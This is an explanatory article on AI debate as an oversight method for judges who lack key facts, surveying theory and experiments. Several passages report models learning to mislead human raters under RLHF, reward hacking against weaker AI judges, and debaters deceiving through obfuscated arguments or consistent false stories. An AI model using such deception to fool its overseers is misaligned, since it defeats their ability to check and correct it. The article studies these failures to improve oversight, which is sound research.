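# Does AI debate help an overseer when the dispute turns on facts the overseer lacks?

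## How AI debate is meant to help a judge who knows less

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge would reach the truth more often by hearing two rivals, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, than by working alone.

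A judge can need help because the reasoning is hard, as in a long mathematical proof, or because the judge lacks a fact, such as what a document contains or what happened on a certain day. The theory of debate developed mainly around hard reasoning, but many of the best-known experiments hid a text from the judge, so the judge lacked facts.

### Why approval is a poor guide when the overseer cannot check

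Debate is one form of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as supervising systems more intelligent than humans. Supervision can also be hard when the gap is smaller. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of asking an AI system for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell which of two drafts is better, and so cannot give useful feedback.

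Feedback matters because developers train models on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This process raises approval, which matches correctness only when the raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

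Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much human approval of a model's answers can rise without the answers becoming more accurate. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers, using a reward that imitated earlier human judgments of such arguments. They then gave 35 hired readers the passage, the model's argument and three minutes per question. Training raised the readers' approval by 6 percentage points and barely changed how often the model was right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The readers' comments indicated that the model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it. These readers had the passage and were only short of time, so a judge without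 the passage would be in a worse position.

Replacing the human raters with an AI model does not remove the difficulty. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the only source of reward. After an early peak, the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising, and the weaker model's verdicts became less and less accurate. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds and exploits the judge's systematic errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that human labels are also expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so the labels fit the model less well as its behaviour changes.

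### One debate, from question to verdict

In the 2018 proposal, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which side gave the more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither side benefits from leaving an opponent's false statement unchallenged.

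Irving and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, Alice has no answer, and Bob wins. The traveller never hears most of the relevant facts, such as what the beaches are like or how warm Alaska is in summer. If both debaters are strong, the traveller does not need to, because Alice would have used a better objection if she had one. Her choice of objection is therefore evidence about all the arguments she did not make.

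In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debater receives one of two possible answers to defend, so one of them has to argue for a falsehood. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. The judge then reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words, and chooses an answer. In the original proposal, nobody has to lie, because the debaters pick their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters assign sides so that, knowing the right answer, they can count how often the honest side wins.

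When developers use debate for training, the judge's verdict determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues set the writer of a solution against a critic and had the judge model vote eight times on each debate. If the writer won six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. In general, one side receives *r* and the other 1 − *r*. A single model can play both sides and improve against itself, as programs do in chess and Go. After training, it can state its answer without a debate.

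All of this depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a false statement gives the opponent an opening, so a system that learns to win learns to be honest, and both sides would end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The researchers treated the claim as something to test in each setting, and they gave reasons to doubt it. Judges may believe what they already want to believe, or lose track of a long argument. Training a system to be convincing also sounds like training it to deceive, and the only protection is an opponent able to point out the deception. A follow-up article, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), compares debate to an amplifier that would add reasoning power to a judge above some threshold of ability and magnify the weaknesses of a judge below it, though it describes the threshold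 as an intuition.

### Narrowing a large question to a small one

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast but limited algorithm, *H*, whose running time is polynomial: it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, *H* can answer only the questions it can compute for itself, a class known as P. Now let a powerful system hand *H* a proposed solution *x* to check. The judge's reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify, as a completed sudoku is. Add an opponent who may reply with any objection *y*, and the answer to question *q* is yes exactly when

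∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and so extends the range of questions *H* can decide. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, that range is PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in many board games of limited length falls within it.

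Counting prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are among the first 2³⁰ numbers, a little over a billion, before a judge who can test one number but not all of them. Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up. If the total is false, at least one of the counts must be too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the false part, and after thirty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime and decides the debate. A dishonest Alice can delay exposure but not avoid it, and an honest Alice cannot lose because Bob never has a false count to point to.

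Later work shows that such a judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other either accepts it or points to one step as wrong. The judge checks only the disputed step. For a computation built from *s* elementary logic gates, the judge inspects at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. These theorems assume ideal players, and Irving and colleagues present their own earlier version only as an analogy. They hoped, by this analogy, that supervisors could oversee work beyond their own limits.

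But the chain of challenges must always end at something the judge can settle without help. In the prime-counting game, that is a test the judge can run. In the proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the dispute may come down to one piece of the original input, which the judge can read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) models human judgment as an oracle, a device that answers any question the debate protocol sends it. Real people can't answer every question of fact. Someone who can follow any argument may have no way to tell whether a letter was sent on a certain day, and splitting the question into smaller ones does not give them the missing evidence.

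Irving and colleagues recognised this limit in their 2018 proposal. They allow debaters to reveal small parts of material too large for the judge to take in, such as a section of a web page, provided that what they reveal cannot be a lie. They point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* accordingly lists "some checkable facts" among the requirements for a debate experiment, meaning facts that the judge either recognises as true once they are presented or can look up. Even the vacation debate ends on a fact the traveller can check, which is how long the expedited passport service takes.

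### Hidden texts, QuALITY and consultancy

Researchers have often tested debate by hiding facts from the judge, at first for a practical reason. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues suggested letting extra knowledge stand in for better thinking, by giving the debaters information the judge could not see. This set-up is now called information asymmetry. Their own trial used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image, and each named a digit, one of them falsely. They then took turns revealing six pixels in all to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. They could choose pixels that misled the judge, but they could not fake any. Given six pixels chosen at random, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though the dishonest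 one could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one of them to succeed.

Experiments in language use a text instead of the image. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) distinguishes tasks in which the debaters receive an article that the judge does not from "closed" tasks, which have no article and in which the debaters' advantage is their own knowledge and skill. The judge's work differs between the two, and Elasky and colleagues contrast recovering hidden source material with checking whether a visible answer is correct.

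The hidden text usually comes from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) presents 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English stories and articles, which average some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers had read each text in full. Other people then had only 45 seconds to skim the text and answer each question, and the roughly half of questions that most of them got wrong became the hard subset. Readers with the text and unlimited time agreed on the accepted answer for 93.5% of questions in a test sample, and for 89.1% of the hard ones. So people who have the texts can generally find the answers in them.

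For their debates, Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science-fiction stories and kept two options for each, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The judges could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as verbatim. General knowledge was almost no help because the stories were fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in either answer, which amounts to guessing. This is close to a pure case of missing facts, but a judge who receives one sentence from the story may still have some interpreting to do. Pang and colleagues' readers rated 81.3% of the hard questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context.

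To test whether a second debater helps, experimenters need a comparison without one. They usually use consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the expert before deciding. The consultant gets twice the space of a single debater, so the judge sees as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces an unreliable system and nobody else is there to object. It is deliberately harsh, since a model trained by RLHF might well give the right answer more than half the time.

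### A bridge inspection

Suppose a judge has to decide whether anyone inspected a certain bridge last year. One advocate argues that somebody did, because the county requires an inspection every twelve months, the budget set aside money for it, and the same engineer had done the job nine years running. The other argues that nobody did, because the engineer retired in March, the county was still advertising the post in November, and no one who lives nearby remembers a lane closure. The first replies that a contractor could have stood in. The second answers that there would then be an invoice, but the accounts for the year are not out yet. Both are arguing well, and they have narrowed the dispute about as far as they can, to whether the county's files hold a signed inspection report dated last year. The judge understands that question but cannot answer it, because neither advocate has produced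 the report and the judge has no access to the files.

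## Telling a missing fact from a hard argument

To test whether a judge lacks only facts, an overseer can give the judge everything the debaters have, with enough time to read it, and see whether the disagreement goes away. In the bridge dispute, the overseer would hand over the county's files and ask the judge again. Finding a signed report dated last year, or a complete set of reports with none for that bridge, would settle the dispute and confirm that the files were all the judge lacked.

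### Sorting disputes with the full record

This test makes more sense on a sample of questions, before deciding whether debate suits the rest, because a judge who can read the whole record for every question has little use for a debate about what is in it. The judge also needs more than the three minutes per question that Wen and colleagues gave their readers. Some records are too large for anyone to read, and Irving and colleagues give the examples of a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky and the entire internet.

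If the judge settles the dispute with the record in hand, it was a missing-fact dispute, and the overseer should then ask which debaters had the deciding fact. If the judge still cannot settle it, the overseer should ask whether the judge can name a document or observation that would. A judge who can name one is missing a fact that the debaters are missing too. A judge who cannot is probably facing a reasoning dispute. That gives four cases:

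| Who has the deciding fact | The judge, given the full record | What an honest debater can do |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | settles the dispute | contradict a false statement and show the source, if the rules allow it |
| One debater | settles the dispute | show the fact, or, without it, only ask questions |
| Nobody | cannot settle it, but can say what would | argue that the answer is unknown |
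| Everyone, including the judge | cannot settle it and knows of nothing to ask for | point to the faulty step, if there is one and the debater can find it |

Debates about a hidden story belong in the top row, since both debaters have read it and each knows when the other is lying about it. Debate helps less when only one debater has the material. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, but an opposing system that has never seen the records cannot tell which statements about them are false.

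When nobody has the fact, the right verdict is that the answer is unknown. Irving and colleagues suggested that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the second condition, a debater could win any debate by saying that nobody can know. They expected an overseer to notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but thought the overseer might miss a debater who should have admitted ignorance and instead gave an answer that was accepted. Experiments that assign each debater one of two answers don't allow debaters to plead ignorance.

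A dispute can also change type during a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes an AI system that submits a large change to a program, while a second system looks for faults. The second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second replies that a library it calls does not behave as the first assumes. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second says that a different version is installed. The code was too complex for the judge to follow, but the dispute is now about a version number that the judge can look up. The judge therefore needs to classify the last disagreement, and the opening question may be a poor guide to its type.

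### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A judge who has all the facts can still be confused by the argument. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI held debates between people about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They had also tried debates about a text that the judge saw only in quotations, but settled on physics because its concepts would confuse a lay judge. They avoided questions that rested on observation alone, such as one about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a loose coiled spring. Videos clearly showed the answer to anyone who watched them, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation to use in their arguments.

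The physics debates exposed a problem that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge has no good way to tell the flawed argument from the sound one.

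Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would in effect have to factor the number to keep identifying the false one as the dishonest debater divides the range further. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They found the physics versions harder to tell from honest arguments.

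They also give a recipe for building such an argument. The debater repeatedly asserts supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove any conclusion. Honest arguments about the same puzzles were not much tidier. The team mapped out two of them, and each map had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it.

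Giving the judge the record does not help here, because no document is missing. A borderline case arises when the honest debater is confident that the conclusion is false from having worked through many similar problems, and the judge lacks that experience. Barnes and Christiano separate what a system knows by step-by-step reasoning, which debate can examine, from what it has learned by generalising from data. Khan and colleagues raise a similar worry about knowledge that a model absorbed in training and cannot easily cite. Such knowledge is a kind of missing fact, but the debater has no source to show the judge.

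One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the argument short by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can locate an error, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing from an argument whose flaw is hidden even from her. The researchers prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the true ones, using not much more computation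 than she does.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some sound arguments by giving many of their parts a low probability. Alice can rely on winning with a true claim only if she has a "stable" way to break it up, meaning that small changes in the parts' probabilities do not greatly change the probability of the whole. If every efficient breakdown is unstable, she loses even though she is right. Even a stable breakdown does not give the overseer any facts they lack. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability by the probability of each part given the others, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each part by itself.

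### How much of the judge's difficulty is missing text

An experimenter can estimate how much of a judge's difficulty comes from missing facts and how much from hard arguments by testing the judge with the record, without it, and after a debate. Khan and colleagues did this using debates about science-fiction stories hidden from the judge. A judge model that saw only the question and two possible answers was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It was right 75.6% of the time after reading a debate and 92.5% with the full story.

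The judge's accuracy was therefore 92.5 − 48 = 44.5 percentage points lower without the text. Debate recovered 75.6 − 48 = 27.6 of those points, or about 62%. Khan and colleagues compute the same ratio, which they call "performance gap recovered", and report about 60% on a set of 400 questions. The other 16.9 points depended on text that the debaters had but that was not used well in the debate.

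The judge lost the remaining 7.5 points even with the whole story in front of it, so more text could not recover them. The judge may have misread the story, the question may have been ambiguous, or the accepted answer may have been wrong. If the judge guesses whenever it is unsure, it will be right half the time, so 7.5 points of error could mean that about 15% of the questions stayed unsettled. These figures are averages, so an experimenter would have to check the full-record judge's errors one by one to find out which questions they were.

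The ratio is less certain for human judges. They scored 60% without help and 88% after a debate, but Khan and colleagues did not test any of them with the full story. Khan and colleagues instead took the 89% that Pang and colleagues' readers scored on hard questions as a lower bound on human accuracy with the text. Debate recovered about 97% of the gap if that accuracy is actually 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

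In all of these debates, the software marked quotations that matched the story, and the judge knew to trust only those. The 62% was measured with this authenticated evidence, so it may not hold for a judge who has only the debaters' word.

### Why words alone cannot settle a missing fact

Suppose the first advocate says, "I have seen the report. It is dated 14 June and the contractor signed it." The second says that no such report exists. The first advocate could make the same claim, down to the date, whether or not the report exists. Khan and colleagues recognise that their own set-up would have this problem without verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story and the judge would have no way to find out.

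A short argument from game theory shows that no amount of skill on the judge's part gets around this. Call the two possible worlds *A*, in which somebody inspected the bridge, and *B*, in which nobody did. One debater always argues for *A* and the other for *B*. Assume that:

- each debater cares only about the verdict;
- each can say the same things in world *A* as in world *B*;
- the judge sees only what they say.

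Suppose the judge reaches a verdict by any rule that depends only on the transcript, and let *J*(*t*) be the probability that the judge decides for *A* after reading transcript *t*. One debater wants *J*(*t*) to be high and the other wants it to be low, so the debate is a zero-sum game. The game is the same in both worlds, because the moves are the same by assumption and the payoffs depend only on the transcript.

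Every finite zero-sum game has a value, and a debate with a limit on words and rounds is finite. The value here is a number *v* such that the debater for *A* can make the average chance of winning at least *v*, whatever the opponent does, and the debater for *B* can keep it from going higher. Since the game is the same in both worlds, so is its value. If both debaters play as well as possible,

P(verdict *A* | world *A*) = P(verdict *A* | world *B*) = *v*.

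The verdict carries no information about which world the judge is in, so if the two worlds are equally likely, the judge is right with probability ½*v* + ½(1 − *v*) = ½.

Suppose 50 of 100 bridges were inspected, and a judge finds the advocate arguing "inspected" convincing 70% of the time, whether or not the bridge was inspected. The judge correctly says "inspected" for 35 of the 50 inspected bridges and wrongly says it for 35 of the other 50. The judge is also right about the remaining 15 uninspected bridges, which makes 50 correct verdicts in total. If 80 of the bridges had been inspected, a judge could be right 80 times by always saying "inspected", and listening to the debates would not improve on that.

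The transcripts need not look the same in both worlds. If a judge notices that liars tend to leave out dates and starts to distrust any account without one, that new rule creates a new game, in which a liar who plays well will supply a date. Longer debates and questions from the judge do not help either, because both are part of the same game. A debater can play the best strategy without knowing the truth, since that strategy is the same in either world. The result therefore applies whether both debaters have the fact, only one has it, or nobody does.

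This does depend on the debaters having fixed sides. In the original proposal they choose their own answers, so both may tell the truth and agree. If the judge picks a winner at random whenever they disagree, a debater neither gains nor loses by switching to a lie. Both can keep telling the truth, but both telling the same lie would be just as stable, so the reward gives them no reason to prefer the truth.

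Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, they bind nobody, and the listener cannot check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender who speaks to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the report can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer. For example, a builder who wants a slightly bigger budget than the client would choose can credibly say whether a job is large or small, but cannot credibly state its exact cost.

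A debater with a fixed side has no such overlap with the judge, because its goal is the same verdict whatever the facts are. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat this as a special case, separate from the one in which sender and receiver have exactly opposite interests. When their interests are exactly opposite, every equilibrium leaves both parties no better off than "babbling", in which messages have nothing to do with the facts. A debater defending the right answer shares the judge's goal, but the judge has trouble identifying it because a debater defending the wrong answer would behave the same way.

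*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a conflict in which messages are free and every type of sender, good or bad, wants the receiver to cooperate. The receiver learns nothing useful from any finite number of rounds of back-and-forth conversation. The model has no rival to contradict the sender, but the argument about the bridge shows that adding a rival who also has only words would not help the judge.

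### What lets the truth back in

The result fails if one debater can do something in one world that is impossible in the other. Suppose a report with a genuine county seal can exist only if somebody inspected the bridge, and the first advocate will certainly have the report if it exists. The judge can then always be right by deciding for *A* when the advocate produces the report and for *B* otherwise.

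Such evidence can help the judge even if nobody reveals it. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. They may say anything, but each may reveal one pixel, which always shows its true colour. Suppose Alice says that a certain point is the cat's green eye. If Bob knows that the point is not green, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she is right about the colour. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. Nearly all of the players' claims went unverified, but an opponent who knew the answer could have checked any of them.

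The judge's own knowledge or checks can also break the symmetry, as in the prime-counting and vacation debates. If a judge can find the answer independently in a fraction *q* of cases and guesses in the rest, accuracy rises from ½ to ½ + *q*/2. Debate can then help by showing the judge which fact to look up, which matters when each check takes a lot of time or money.

The remaining possibility is that the debaters do not lie as well as the theory assumes. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers chose tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this. When they removed the quotations and left only arguments, the judge became less accurate, which they attributed to lying becoming easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect described in its title,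 but its questions were subjective, so it could not measure whether judges reached the right answer. A model that believes something false would presumably also be more persuasive when arguing for it.

A debater that is reluctant to lie behaves as though it would be penalised for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In between, lying is possible but penalised. An overseer can check some claims after the verdict and penalise false ones, as long as someone can eventually establish the facts. This is more dependable than relying on a debater's existing reluctance to lie, which training that rewards only winning tends to remove.

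### A judge who can look, but looks in the wrong place

Unlike the judge in the derivation, most judges can check something, but Chiesa and colleagues show that this may not be enough. They ask whether a verifier, who plays the part of the judge, can confirm a claim about confidential data without learning the data. The verifier can consult an oracle, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test.

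Their proof uses a table of random zeros and ones, with *m* columns and 2*ᵐ* rows. The claim is that some row contains only zeros. A prover who knows which row it is can check it with *m* look-ups, but a verifier who doesn't know has almost no chance of finding it. If the rows are molecules and the columns are safety tests, with a zero for each test passed, the claim is that some molecule passes every test.

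Suppose the table has no row of zeros and the claim is false, which happens with a probability of about 37% for a large table. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that it is all zeros, and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if it were. Now suppose that row really is all zeros and the rest of the table is unchanged. An honest prover would send exactly the same messages, so the verifier can't tell the two cases apart without looking at that row, however many other rows it checks. A reliable verifier has to reject the claim in the first case and accept it in the second, so it must look at the row, and in doing so it learns the secret.

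Chiesa and colleagues extend this to debates in which only one side has the confidential data. They treat the judge and the opponent as a single verifier, and the same proof shows that the two together must learn enough to recover the secret. If both debaters start with the data, there is no privacy to protect, because either can tell the judge.

For the bridge, this means a judge could spend a week on the budget, the job advertisement and the neighbours' memories and learn nothing decisive if all of them would be the same either way. But the proof relies on a table in which no entry gives any information about another, a stricter condition than most real cases meet. Real inspections leave traces such as invoices and road closures, and a judge who cannot get the report may be able to check one of those.

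The researchers also found a way around their own result if the source signs its answers. Like the county's seal, a digital signature gives the honest side something a liar cannot copy, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If the doctor or laboratory signs each answer, the prover can use standard cryptographic methods to show that it holds genuine answers supporting the claim, without revealing them. The verifier then doesn't need to consult the source or have an honest opponent, but it does have to trust the signer to sign only true answers and keep the key safe.

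### Does cross-examination help?

Barnes and colleagues added a version of lawyers' cross-examination to debate to deal with ambiguous language. In one of their debates, about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater said that "its displacement increases" when the air escapes. This was true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together, and the debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument their opponent attacked.

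Under their rules, a debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making an earlier statement. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit what came later. The questioner may do this roughly ten times and show the judge any of the answers. A dishonest debater must either keep to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or give answers that contradict each other. In theory, this expands the range of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so it does not cover disputes in which only one of them has the fact.

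Cross-examination tests whether a story is consistent, so a consistent false story can pass. An advocate who decides in advance that the report is dated 14 June and signed by a particular contractor can give every questioner the same answers. The equal-value argument still applies, because the questions and the possible answers are the same whether or not the report exists.

Asking several copies of a debater the same question separately may still catch a careless liar. Copies of an honest debater agree because they have all read the same file. Copies of a liar must each invent any detail they did not settle beforehand, so they may give different answers when asked, for example, about the weather on the day of the inspection. The method fails against a debater that has prepared well enough, which a system could do by writing a complete false report before the debate or by always making up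 details in the same way.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical protocol also called cross-examination, but it works differently. One debater goes through a computation and reports, at each step, how likely a certain result is. The other can stop at any step and dispute the figure. The verifier then consults an oracle many times, averages its answers, and rules against the first debater if the reported figure is too far from that average. Distortions within the allowed margin go unpunished. The oracle can stand for human judgment, search results or a sensor reading, and the verifier consults it directly, without relying on either debater's account of what its answers would be.

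## Debates over a text the judge cannot read

To test whether debate helps a judge who lacks relevant facts, researchers show the debaters material that the judge cannot see and ask the judge to choose between two answers. The experiments differ in how much of this material the debaters can reveal and in whether the judge can tell that what they reveal is genuine.

### Four or six pixels of a digit

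In the digit game that Irving and colleagues built in 2018, the debaters revealed only four or six pixels of an image to the judge, all of them genuine. The researchers had trained the judge on inked pixels chosen at random, but the debaters needed no training. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 ways the game might continue and checked how the judge would rule, so both sides played close to their best. At the end, the judge chose whichever of the two named digits looked more likely.

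With four pixels instead of six, the honest side's win rate fell from 88.9% to 85.2%, while the classifier's accuracy on random pixels fell from 59.4% to 48.2%. The win rates and accuracies are not fully comparable, because the classifier on its own had to choose among ten digits and the judge of a debate only between two. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar named no digit in advance, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The honest side then won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Both figures are still higher than the classifier's accuracy on random pixels, even though an opponent trying to mislead the judge picked half the pixels. But when the honest side had to move first with only four pixels, it won just 51.0% of the time.

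Most of the successful lies in the main version involved an 8 or a 9, and a liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. A 5 differs from an 8 mainly in the blank patch where the 8 has a stroke, and the honest debater had no way to show that patch. Debates about stories have the same difficulty, because a debater cannot quote what a text leaves out.

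### Hired writers and judges in a hurry

The first large experiments with stories found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY. For each question, a writer argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and supported it with one to three short passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus of ten cents when a judge accepted their correct answer and fifty cents when a judge accepted their wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

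The 194 judges, recruited online, could open the story, but only for 90 seconds. Clicking on a quoted passage took them to its place in the text, so they could confirm that the quotation was real and read the lines around it. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quoted passages, and some saw the arguments as well. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges answered 68.0% of these correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with the passages and arguments. On the remaining questions too, judges who saw the arguments did slightly worse than judges who saw the passages without them. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 91 judges who replied said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, in some cases after being misled by them.

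Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers had worked separately, without answering each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a second round, in which ten professional writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments, with quotations of their own. The team tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes for each judgment and the option to abstain. After reading both rounds, these judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With the quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often and were wrong about equally often with and without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without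 arguments was statistically significant.

One question in this experiment asks about the main concern of an alien ship. In both answers, the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, but in the wrong answer, the recipients are bounty hunters. The honest writer objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other writer infers them from a line where the ship mentions its "masters". A judge can confirm the honest writer's point only by searching the whole story, because no quotation can prove it.

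The judges in Parrish and colleagues' study could do some of that searching themselves, so they depended less on the debaters than a judge with no access to the text would. Even when they saw no arguments, they received quotations chosen by both sides, so the arguments had to improve on a strong baseline. These results therefore leave open whether debate helps a judge who would otherwise know nothing about the story.

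### Student debaters and a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read any of the story except what the debaters quoted. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the judge could trust to be accurate. The judge could question the debaters, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

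Judges aimed for a high score, which was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some of them, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took the place of the human experts.

| Type of session | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters, out of 500) | Average score |
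|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after hearing two people debate than after questioning one consultant. Nearly all had started at about 50%, so both formats gave them a good deal of information. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because the debaters considered some of the official answers doubtful or wrong. The difference between the formats is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judges decided about 24 of the human debates wrongly, and one more mistake would have pushed p above the usual 0.05 threshold.

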